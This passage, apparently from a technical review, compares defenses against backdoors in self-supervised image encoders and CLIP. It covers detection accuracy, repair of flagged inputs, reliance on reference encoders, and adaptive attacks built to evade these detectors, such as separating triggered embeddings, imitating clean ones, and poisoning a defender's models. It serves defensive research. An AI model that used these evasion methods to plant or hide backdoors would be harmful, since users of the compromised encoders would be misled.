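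The energy distinguished triggered images from clean ones with an average AUC of 0.94 over seven attacks on encoders trained without text, and 0.95 over two attacks on CLIP. A high energy doesn't prove that the encoder has a backdoor, since a natural adversarial example can cause the same disagreement. The energy detected adversarial examples less reliably, with an average AUC of 0.76 over five kinds of attack.

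### What the mutual-information bound covers

Chen and colleagues also prove that an ideal energy function would separate matched from mismatched examples. Let *S* be the suspect encoder's embedding and *R* the references' embeddings. The ideal energy is

$$E^*(S,R)=-\log p(S\mid R)+\psi(R)$$

where $p(S\mid R)$ is the probability density of the suspect embedding given the references. The extra term ψ depends only on the references and cancels out below. The energy is high when the suspect embedding is surprising in view of what the references output. The average energies then satisfy

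$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*]\ \ge\ I(S;R)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the references on clean images. The more information the encoders share, the larger the gap must be.

In a simplified case, suppose each encoder outputs only "dog" or "ship", both equally common, and the two encoders agree on 90 percent of pictures. The average energy is 0.33 for matched examples. If the outputs come from two randomly chosen pictures, they agree only half the time, and the average energy is 1.20. The gap is 0.88, well above the mutual information of 0.37.

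The proof covers only random mismatches, in which the suspect embedding comes from an independently chosen picture. An attacker's mismatches need not be random, because the attacker chooses the target and may also choose which pictures to put the trigger on. If a trigger makes the encoder embed pickup trucks as other trucks, the embeddings may still fit the references quite well, and the proof doesn't cover the gap in that case. The proof also concerns averages for an ideal function, whereas the defender has a trained approximation and must judge individual pictures. A second proof does cover individual pictures, but only for random mismatches and with further assumptions about how the energies vary.

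The experiments suggest that real attacks are harder to detect than random mismatches. In an experiment on training the network, its AUC, apparently for telling matched examples from mismatched ones, was at least 0.998 for two backdoored encoders. In the main tests, which used actual triggers, its AUC for the same two attacks was about 0.95.

### Repairing a flagged input

A customer who rejects every flagged input also rejects some legitimate images, so repairing flagged inputs may be better. The table shows how much accuracy *DEFUSE* and *The Platonic Defense* restored.

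| Method and attacks | Accuracy with trigger, before | After | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFUSE, false captions (CLIP) | 0.0% | 22.0% | 95.2% | 8.0% |
| DEFUSE, BadCLIP | 0.0% | 28.4% | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| Platonic Defense, seven attacks without text | 0.6% | 66.5% | 99.2% | 3.4% |
| Platonic Defense, two attacks on CLIP | 0.4% | 54.8% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

DEFUSE adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture, has the diffusion model remove it, and uses the result instead of the original. This stops most of the attacks, but the CLIP encoders classify fewer than 30 percent of the repaired pictures correctly, compared with about 60 percent of clean pictures. The diffusion model takes its description from the suspect encoder, so a triggered picture gives it the wrong description, which may explain the low accuracy.

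*The Platonic Defense* repairs the embedding instead of the picture. It applies the idea of a diffusion model to embeddings, training a network *D* to remove noise from a clean embedding *z* with the help of the reference embeddings *r*. The loss is proportional to

$$\left\|D(z+\sigma\epsilon,\,r,\,\sigma)-z\right\|^2$$

where ε is random noise and σ here is its strength. At test time, the network moves the embedding step by step toward one that fits the references. Clean accuracy didn't suffer. It rose slightly, to 77.5 percent, in the tests on encoders trained without text.

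Repair worked less well than average against one attack, Noisy Alignment, which the same group developed. Its ASR was still 18.2 percent after repair. Training the detector and the repair network together lowered this to 4.2 percent.

Without references, it is much harder to find the right embedding. Chen and colleagues tried adjusting a triggered embedding so that DeDe's decoder could reproduce the picture better. On a BadEncoder encoder, one setting lowered the attack success rate from 100 to 22.5 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 88.4 to 47.4 percent. Accuracy on triggered pictures never exceeded 0.2 percent. Reducing reconstruction error could move an embedding away from the target, but not to the correct class.

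TrojanDec repairs the image without a reference encoder. It selects the masked copy whose embedding differs most from the original's, since that copy probably hides the whole trigger, and uses a diffusion model to fill in the masked square. For an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 1.4 percent on STL-10 and to 18.9 percent on SVHN. The rate for a clean encoder on SVHN was 23.4 percent, so the backdoor seems to have little remaining effect.

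It isn't clear how often the repaired pictures get the right label. *TrojanDec* reports that filling in the square raised accuracy from 65.7 to 73.2 percent on STL-10 and from 37.8 to 60.2 percent on SVHN, but the higher figures are identical to the accuracies reported elsewhere for clean pictures. The method wrongly flagged only about 0.1 percent of the clean SVHN pictures, so repairing those couldn't have raised accuracy by 22 points. The lower figures must come from some other set of pictures, and the comparison doesn't establish how accurately triggered pictures are labeled after repair.

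### Running costs

TrojanDec needs no training for detection and takes 1.9 milliseconds per input on an A100, a data-center graphics card. Checking one small picture takes 325 queries to the encoder, counting the original, and a 224-pixel picture takes 65. *TrojanDec* says these queries cost nothing because users can download encoders for free, but that doesn't apply to customers of a paid cloud service, whom the method is also meant to protect.

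The other three methods use only one query per picture but require training for each suspect encoder. DeDe's decoder took 1 hour and 11 minutes to train on 50,000 small images with one consumer graphics card. DEFUSE adapts a much larger model using about 900,000 images, although one pass through them is enough. It then generates a new picture for every input, and accuracy levels off at 20 denoising steps. Chen and colleagues don't give running times.

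The network in *The Platonic Defense* has roughly 340 million weights, based on its published dimensions. That is about four times as many as the ViT-B/16 encoders it was tested on, but it processes only three vectors per image. For detection, most of the added computation probably comes from running the two reference encoders. Repair takes longer because the network runs repeatedly. A version with 10 steps needed 36 runs and restored accuracy to 60.3 percent on average over two attacks, the best result in a comparison of speed settings.

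### Why keep the suspect encoder?

The main objection to *DEFUSE* and *The Platonic Defense* is that a defender who has DINOv2 and SigLIP2 and trusts them could use them instead of the suspect encoder. Neither paper answers this objection or reports how accurate a classifier built directly on the reference encoders would be, which is the comparison a defender would need. DeDe and TrojanDec avoid the objection because they don't use reference encoders.

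The results of *The Platonic Defense* strengthen the objection. After repair, the backdoored CLIP encoders were 64.0 percent accurate on clean pictures. In another experiment in the paper, encoders with the same two backdoors were only 47 to 50 percent accurate without repair. That experiment used a sample of 1,000 pictures, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the large gain suggests that the references supply much of the information in the repaired embeddings.

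Chen and colleagues simulated backdoors in some of their four reference encoders by giving those encoders the triggered picture. For each combination of clean and compromised references, accuracy differed by at most 0.7 points between clean and triggered inputs to the suspect encoder. With no compromised references, it was 62.5 percent for both. These results also suggest that the repaired embedding depends almost entirely on the references, and that the network in effect translates their output into the suspect encoder's coordinates.

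That translation is still useful to someone who has already built a lot on the suspect encoder. A company may have dozens of classifiers, or a search index with millions of stored embeddings, that work only with those coordinates. Vision-language models like LLaVA depend on their encoder in the same way. Repairing inputs could protect these systems until the company can move them to a new encoder. Someone starting a new project has no such reason to keep a suspect encoder.

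A specialized encoder may also be worth keeping, because one pretrained on medical scans might distinguish kinds of tissue that DINOv2 represents almost identically. In that case, a reference encoder could still help detect a chest X-ray that is embedded like an unrelated object, but it might miss a trigger that changes one diagnosis to another, and it couldn't supply the details needed for a repair. DEFUSE's tests on X-rays and skin lesions don't settle this, because the suspect encoder appears to have been CLIP, which is general-purpose.

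### Trusting the reference encoders

Reference encoders can have backdoors too. An unrelated backdoor would rarely matter, because a trigger made for the suspect encoder shouldn't activate it. But an attacker who posts poisoned pictures on the web might plant the same trigger and target in several encoders. Those encoders would then give the same wrong answer, and the energy would stay low.

The test with four references suggests how much the repair method can tolerate. Besides DINOv2 and SigLIP2, it included AIMv2, which learns by generating images and text, and VLM2Vec, which is based on a vision-language model.

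| Compromised references | Accuracy with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| One, other than SigLIP2 | 58.9–59.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 only | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Two, without SigLIP2 | 49.1–52.8% | 0.0–0.5% |
| SigLIP2 and one other | 4.1–7.3% | 46.2–78.2% |
| All except SigLIP2 | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The network doesn't weight the references equally. A compromised SigLIP2 did more damage than the other three combined, probably because the network had learned to rely on it most. Adding references therefore doesn't guarantee protection if one dominates. The main experiments used only SigLIP2 and DINOv2. When both were compromised in this test, the ASR was 70.3 percent, even with two clean references left.

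## Attacks designed to evade these defenses

Each defense relies on some property of a backdoor, such as a small trigger or crowded embeddings. In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows the defense tries to build a backdoor without that property. The defense may still be useful if evading it puts the attacker at enough of a disadvantage, such as a lower attack success rate (ASR) or a need for more access.

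### Triggers that aren't small patches

PatchSearch and TrojanDec look for a small region that controls the embedding. CTRL's whole-image pattern and BLTO's optimized trigger don't fit that assumption.

These triggers have their own drawbacks. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) present INACTIVE, an attack with an optimized trigger too faint for people to notice, and compare it with earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10, BLTO's ASR was 85 to 95 percent, depending on the pretraining method, compared with 62 to 85 percent for CTRL. Of the two, they classify only CTRL's trigger as invisible, so BLTO's higher ASR seems to come with a more visible trigger. They also report that both attacks need downstream data similar to the pretraining data. When they planted CTRL's pattern with BadEncoder's training method and attacked other datasets, the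 ASR ranged from 3 to 98 percent and averaged 29 percent.

Defenders can respond by checking what the picture shows instead of looking for a patch. DEFUSE detected CTRL and BLTO at least as well as it detected SSL-Backdoor's colored square. Chen and colleagues found that it also worked against other triggers, including a pattern blended into the whole picture.

The adaptive tests in *TrojanDec* mostly keep the patch trigger but change its size or position. The first used a trigger 16 pixels wide, one pixel wider than the square TrojanDec uses to hide parts of the image. The share of missed triggers rose only slightly, because hiding a quarter of the trigger is usually enough to change the embedding. This was a mild test, since a 15-pixel square can still hide 88 percent of a 16-pixel trigger. A much larger trigger might still escape detection, for the same reason that oversized squares fail.

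In the second test, the attacker put the trigger at a random position in each picture. The results include those for EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images.

| Downstream task | Triggered images missed | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | ASR, clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0.7% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| SVHN | 1.2% | 98.4% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| EuroSAT | 3.1% | 99.1% | 21.0% | 3.5% |

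The EuroSAT result is a partial failure, although *TrojanDec* presents this as a successful defense. Missed images can account for only about 3 of the 21 points of remaining ASR, so most of it must come from images that TrojanDec flagged but didn't repair properly. Rejecting flagged images instead of repairing them would avoid this problem.

The third test used a blended trigger, but the attack lowered clean accuracy too much and didn't reach a high ASR on STL-10 or EuroSAT. The test therefore provides little evidence of how TrojanDec would handle a successful attack of this kind. Abdelraheem and colleagues did achieve one, planting a blended trigger in CLIP with an ASR above 99 percent.

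### Avoiding the dense region

DECREE flags an encoder if a small pattern (size ratio below 0.1) gives unrelated images almost the same embedding. Feng and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the whole method and trains the encoder to keep the embeddings of triggered images apart while still moving them toward the target. They varied the weight the attacker gave to this separation and trained ten encoders at each setting.

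| Weight on keeping images apart | Clean accuracy | ASR | DECREE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 |

At a weight of 1, the attack evaded DECREE, but its attack success rate (ASR) fell by about 30 percentage points. Raising DECREE's threshold wouldn't help much, because the backdoored encoder's ratio of 0.14 is within the range of clean encoders. The paper's main text gives the starting ASR as 99.9 percent and the target as a digit from SVHN, while the detailed results give 99.7 percent and a truck from STL-10. The truck is more plausible, since the downstream task was STL-10, which has no digits.

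The attacker's two goals conflict because embeddings that are all close to one target must also be fairly close to each other. Suppose every triggered embedding has cosine similarity *c* with the target, where *c* is positive. If *S* is the average similarity over all pairs, as DECREE calculates it, then

$$S\ \ge\ c^2$$

To see why, scale all the embeddings to length 1 and let *m* be their average. The dot product of *m* with the target direction is *c*, so *m* has length at least *c*. The average similarity *S* is the square of *m*'s length, so it is at least *c*².

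If *c* is 0.99, *S* is at least 0.98, so the embeddings must be crowded. If *c* is 0.5, *S* can be as low as 0.25, about the same as for clean images. A classifier might still assign these embeddings to the target class if no other class fits them better. It is therefore hard, but not impossible, for an attack to combine evasion with a high ASR.

Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker will find it quite difficult to achieve both, but their own results do not rule it out. If the ratio and the ASR change evenly between the second and third settings, an encoder would reach the threshold with an ASR of about 87 percent. Even 69.9 percent is higher than SSL-Backdoor achieves in most tests.

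Later attacks reportedly evaded DECREE with a much smaller trade-off. Zhang and colleagues tested six encoders backdoored with INACTIVE, and DECREE's ratios were between 0.15 and 0.39. The average ASR was 99.1 percent, and average clean accuracy was 73.1 percent, compared with 73.0 percent without an attack. Liu and Zhang report ratios of 0.22 and 0.50 for BadVision, their attack on encoders for vision-language models, with an ASR of about 99 percent. DECREE detected BadEncoder on the same two kinds of encoder.

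With BadVision, triggered images still form a dense region of very similar embeddings, but the encoder is less sensitive to the other patterns that DECREE's search might find. A better search could therefore still detect the backdoor in principle. INACTIVE's success is harder to interpret, because its trigger isn't a patch and DECREE might have missed it for that reason alone.

DRUPE makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble the distribution of clean ones. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it had an average ASR of 96.9 percent with a visible patch, so spreading out the embeddings doesn't have to make the attack much less successful. In *DEFUSE*, DECREE did no better than chance against DRUPE, but it did equally poorly against ordinary BadEncoder, so the result doesn't show how much imitating clean embeddings helped DRUPE evade detection.

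All three attacks require control over the encoder's training. INACTIVE also requires the attacker to know which random alterations the original developer used in pretraining. Someone who can only post poisoned pictures online can't shape the embeddings this directly.

### Imitating the distribution of clean embeddings

Some defenses, such as Beatrix, rely on triggered images having unusual embeddings, even if those embeddings don't form one dense group. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 encoders, Beatrix caught 499 of 500 triggered images from BadEncoder but none of 500 from INACTIVE. On STL-10 encoders, it caught 458 from BadEncoder and 5 from INACTIVE.

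Zhang and colleagues' test of ASSET is less convincing. ASSET found only 7.1 percent of INACTIVE's poisoned images, but they describe a poisoning rate of 100 percent, and ASSET's cutoff assumes that at most half of the dataset is poisoned. INACTIVE also works by manipulating training, so a real defender may have no poisoned dataset to filter.

DEFUSE checks whether an embedding matches its particular picture, so it can catch embeddings that look ordinary but are wrong for that picture. Its area under the precision-recall curve for DRUPE was 0.81. It found 80 percent of DRUPE's triggered images, compared with 93 percent of BadEncoder's, with about the same precision. DRUPE's disguise may have helped somewhat, but it didn't hide the mismatch in most images.

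In the same experiment by Chen and colleagues, two other detectors did better on DRUPE than on BadEncoder. Local-density detection scored 0.79 on DRUPE and 0.61 on BadEncoder, and DeDe had a smaller gap in the same direction. This is surprising because DRUPE was designed to evade detection. It may have been easier to detect because its backdoor was stronger in this experiment, with an ASR of 99.8 percent compared with 84.1 percent for BadEncoder.

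*The Platonic Defense* also worked against DRUPE, lowering the ASR from 100 percent to below 0.2 percent after repair. Neither that paper nor *DEFUSE* lists INACTIVE or BadVision among the attacks it tested, so it is unclear how well comparing content works against them.

### Hiding the mismatch from DEFUSE

To evade DEFUSE, an attacker has to make the redrawn picture resemble the original. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker with full access to the suspect encoder, the diffusion model and the reference encoder. This attacker adjusted each triggered picture to raise its similarity score, changing no pixel by more than about 6 percent of its range. The AUC fell to 0.78, compared with 0.90 to 1.00 in the ordinary tests for the three attacks with published AUCs.

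The evasion takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to optimize each picture separately through the whole diffusion process. An ordinary backdoor needs only one trigger, which anyone who knows it can paste on any picture.

A lower AUC also doesn't mean that the attack still works. The adjustment can raise the score by making the reference encoder embed the original picture as the target class, or by moving the suspect encoder's embedding back toward what the picture really shows, which would disable the backdoor. Either change can lower the AUC, so a full test would also measure the ASR on the adjusted pictures.

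Adding random noise to the adjusted pictures raised the AUC to 0.90, which suggests that the adjustments depend on fine details that noise disturbs. An attacker who expected the noise could account for it when making the adjustments. The test didn't include such an attacker, so 0.90 may be too optimistic.

The attacker could instead poison the images that the defender uses to adapt the diffusion model, so that it learns to produce a dog with the trigger when given a banana embedding. Poisoning about 3.3 percent of these images had little effect, though this result doesn't cover heavier poisoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's original training limits what it can learn from a few misleading examples.

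### Compromising the references

Chen and colleagues tested *The Platonic Defense* with four references. It usually still worked when one was compromised, but compromising SigLIP2 alone raised the attack success rate to 25.7 percent, and compromising all four raised it to 100 percent.

The similarity between the repaired embedding and the correct one followed the same pattern, falling from 0.68 with clean references to 0.46 with only SigLIP2 compromised and 0.14 with all four compromised. The experiment measured only repair, but detection would probably suffer too.

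The attacker's main difficulty is getting the same trigger and target into encoders from separate developers. A defender can make this harder by downloading reference encoders from official sources and not revealing which ones they use. Preventing the repair network from relying mostly on one reference would also help.

Chen and colleagues call this an enhanced attack and assume that the attacker knows the defense. But the test only simulates compromised references. It doesn't include an attacker who optimizes a picture to lower the energy, whereas the *DEFUSE* test includes one who optimizes a picture to manipulate the similarity score. An attacker trying to lower the energy would have to fool both the suspect encoder and the references, which should be harder than fooling one encoder.

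Noisy Alignment, a data poisoning attack presented at ICCV in 2025, resisted repair best, although it wasn't designed to evade this defense. It still had an ASR of 18.2 percent after repair, while none of the other six attacks on encoders trained without text had more than 3.3 percent. It was easier to detect than to repair, with a detection AUC of 0.95. Training the detector and repair network together raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 45.8 to 59.6 percent. Chen and colleagues also found that repair with only two denoising steps, which worked well for an attack on CLIP, left accuracy at 11.2 percent for Noisy Alignment, so a customer who shortens the repair to save time might lose most of its benefit.

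### What adaptive tests can't guarantee

Developers who test their own defense against adaptive attacks try only one attacker, or at most a few, so a different strategy may still succeed. For example, DECREE reported that evasion lowered ASR by 30 points, but INACTIVE later evaded it with almost no loss. Tests in attack papers can instead underestimate defenses, since attackers have little reason to tune each defense carefully.

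A certified defense would instead come with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. For example, a defender with labeled data could split the training set into 100 separate parts, train a classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. Each poisoned image can change only one vote. If "dog" wins by 70 votes to 30, an attacker who adds 19 poisoned images can narrow the vote to 51 to 49 but can't change the result.

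This approach doesn't transfer easily to encoders. Pretraining 100 encoders would take a lot of compute, and each would have only a hundredth of the data. Their embeddings would also use different coordinates, so the defender would need a downstream classifier for each encoder before combining their predictions by vote. The proof also wouldn't cover an attacker who supplies the finished encoder.

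Feng and colleagues mention certified robustness in their review of backdoor defenses, most of which need labels. DECREE, TrojanDec, DEFUSE and *The Platonic Defense* don't offer a certificate against adaptive attackers, and their adaptive tests can't substitute for one. A certified defense for self-supervised encoders may still exist elsewhere.

Some of the papers do prove narrower results. *TrojanDec* proves that the random pixels in its masking squares are very unlikely to imitate the trigger. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the probability that a random pattern of *T* pixels differs from the trigger by more than β in total is at least

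$$1-\frac{(2\beta)^T}{T!}$$

For a 100-pixel trigger, the chance of matching the mask to within a total difference of 10, or 0.1 per pixel on average, is below 10⁻²⁷. An attacker therefore has almost no chance of copying the mask this closely, but that doesn't prove that TrojanDec will detect the trigger.

*The Platonic Defense* has a bound on errors for individual pictures, although it covers only random mismatches between embeddings. If γ is the average energy gap between mismatched and matched examples, and κ measures how widely the energies vary, the probability of each kind of error is at most

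$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

Chen and colleagues note that if the energy stays within a fixed range, κ can always be set to half the width of that range. But the average gap can't exceed the width of the range, so γ is then at most 2κ, and the bound can't fall below exp(−1/2), or about 61 percent. For the bound to guarantee an error rate of at most 5 percent, γ has to be at least about 4.9 times κ. The measured gap was about 3.2, so κ would have to be below about 0.66, which the defender would need to establish separately.

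Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker can't use any of the random alterations from pretraining as a trigger against a perfectly trained encoder, because such an encoder gives a picture the same embedding under all of them. But real encoders are never perfectly trained, and the proof doesn't cover other triggers.
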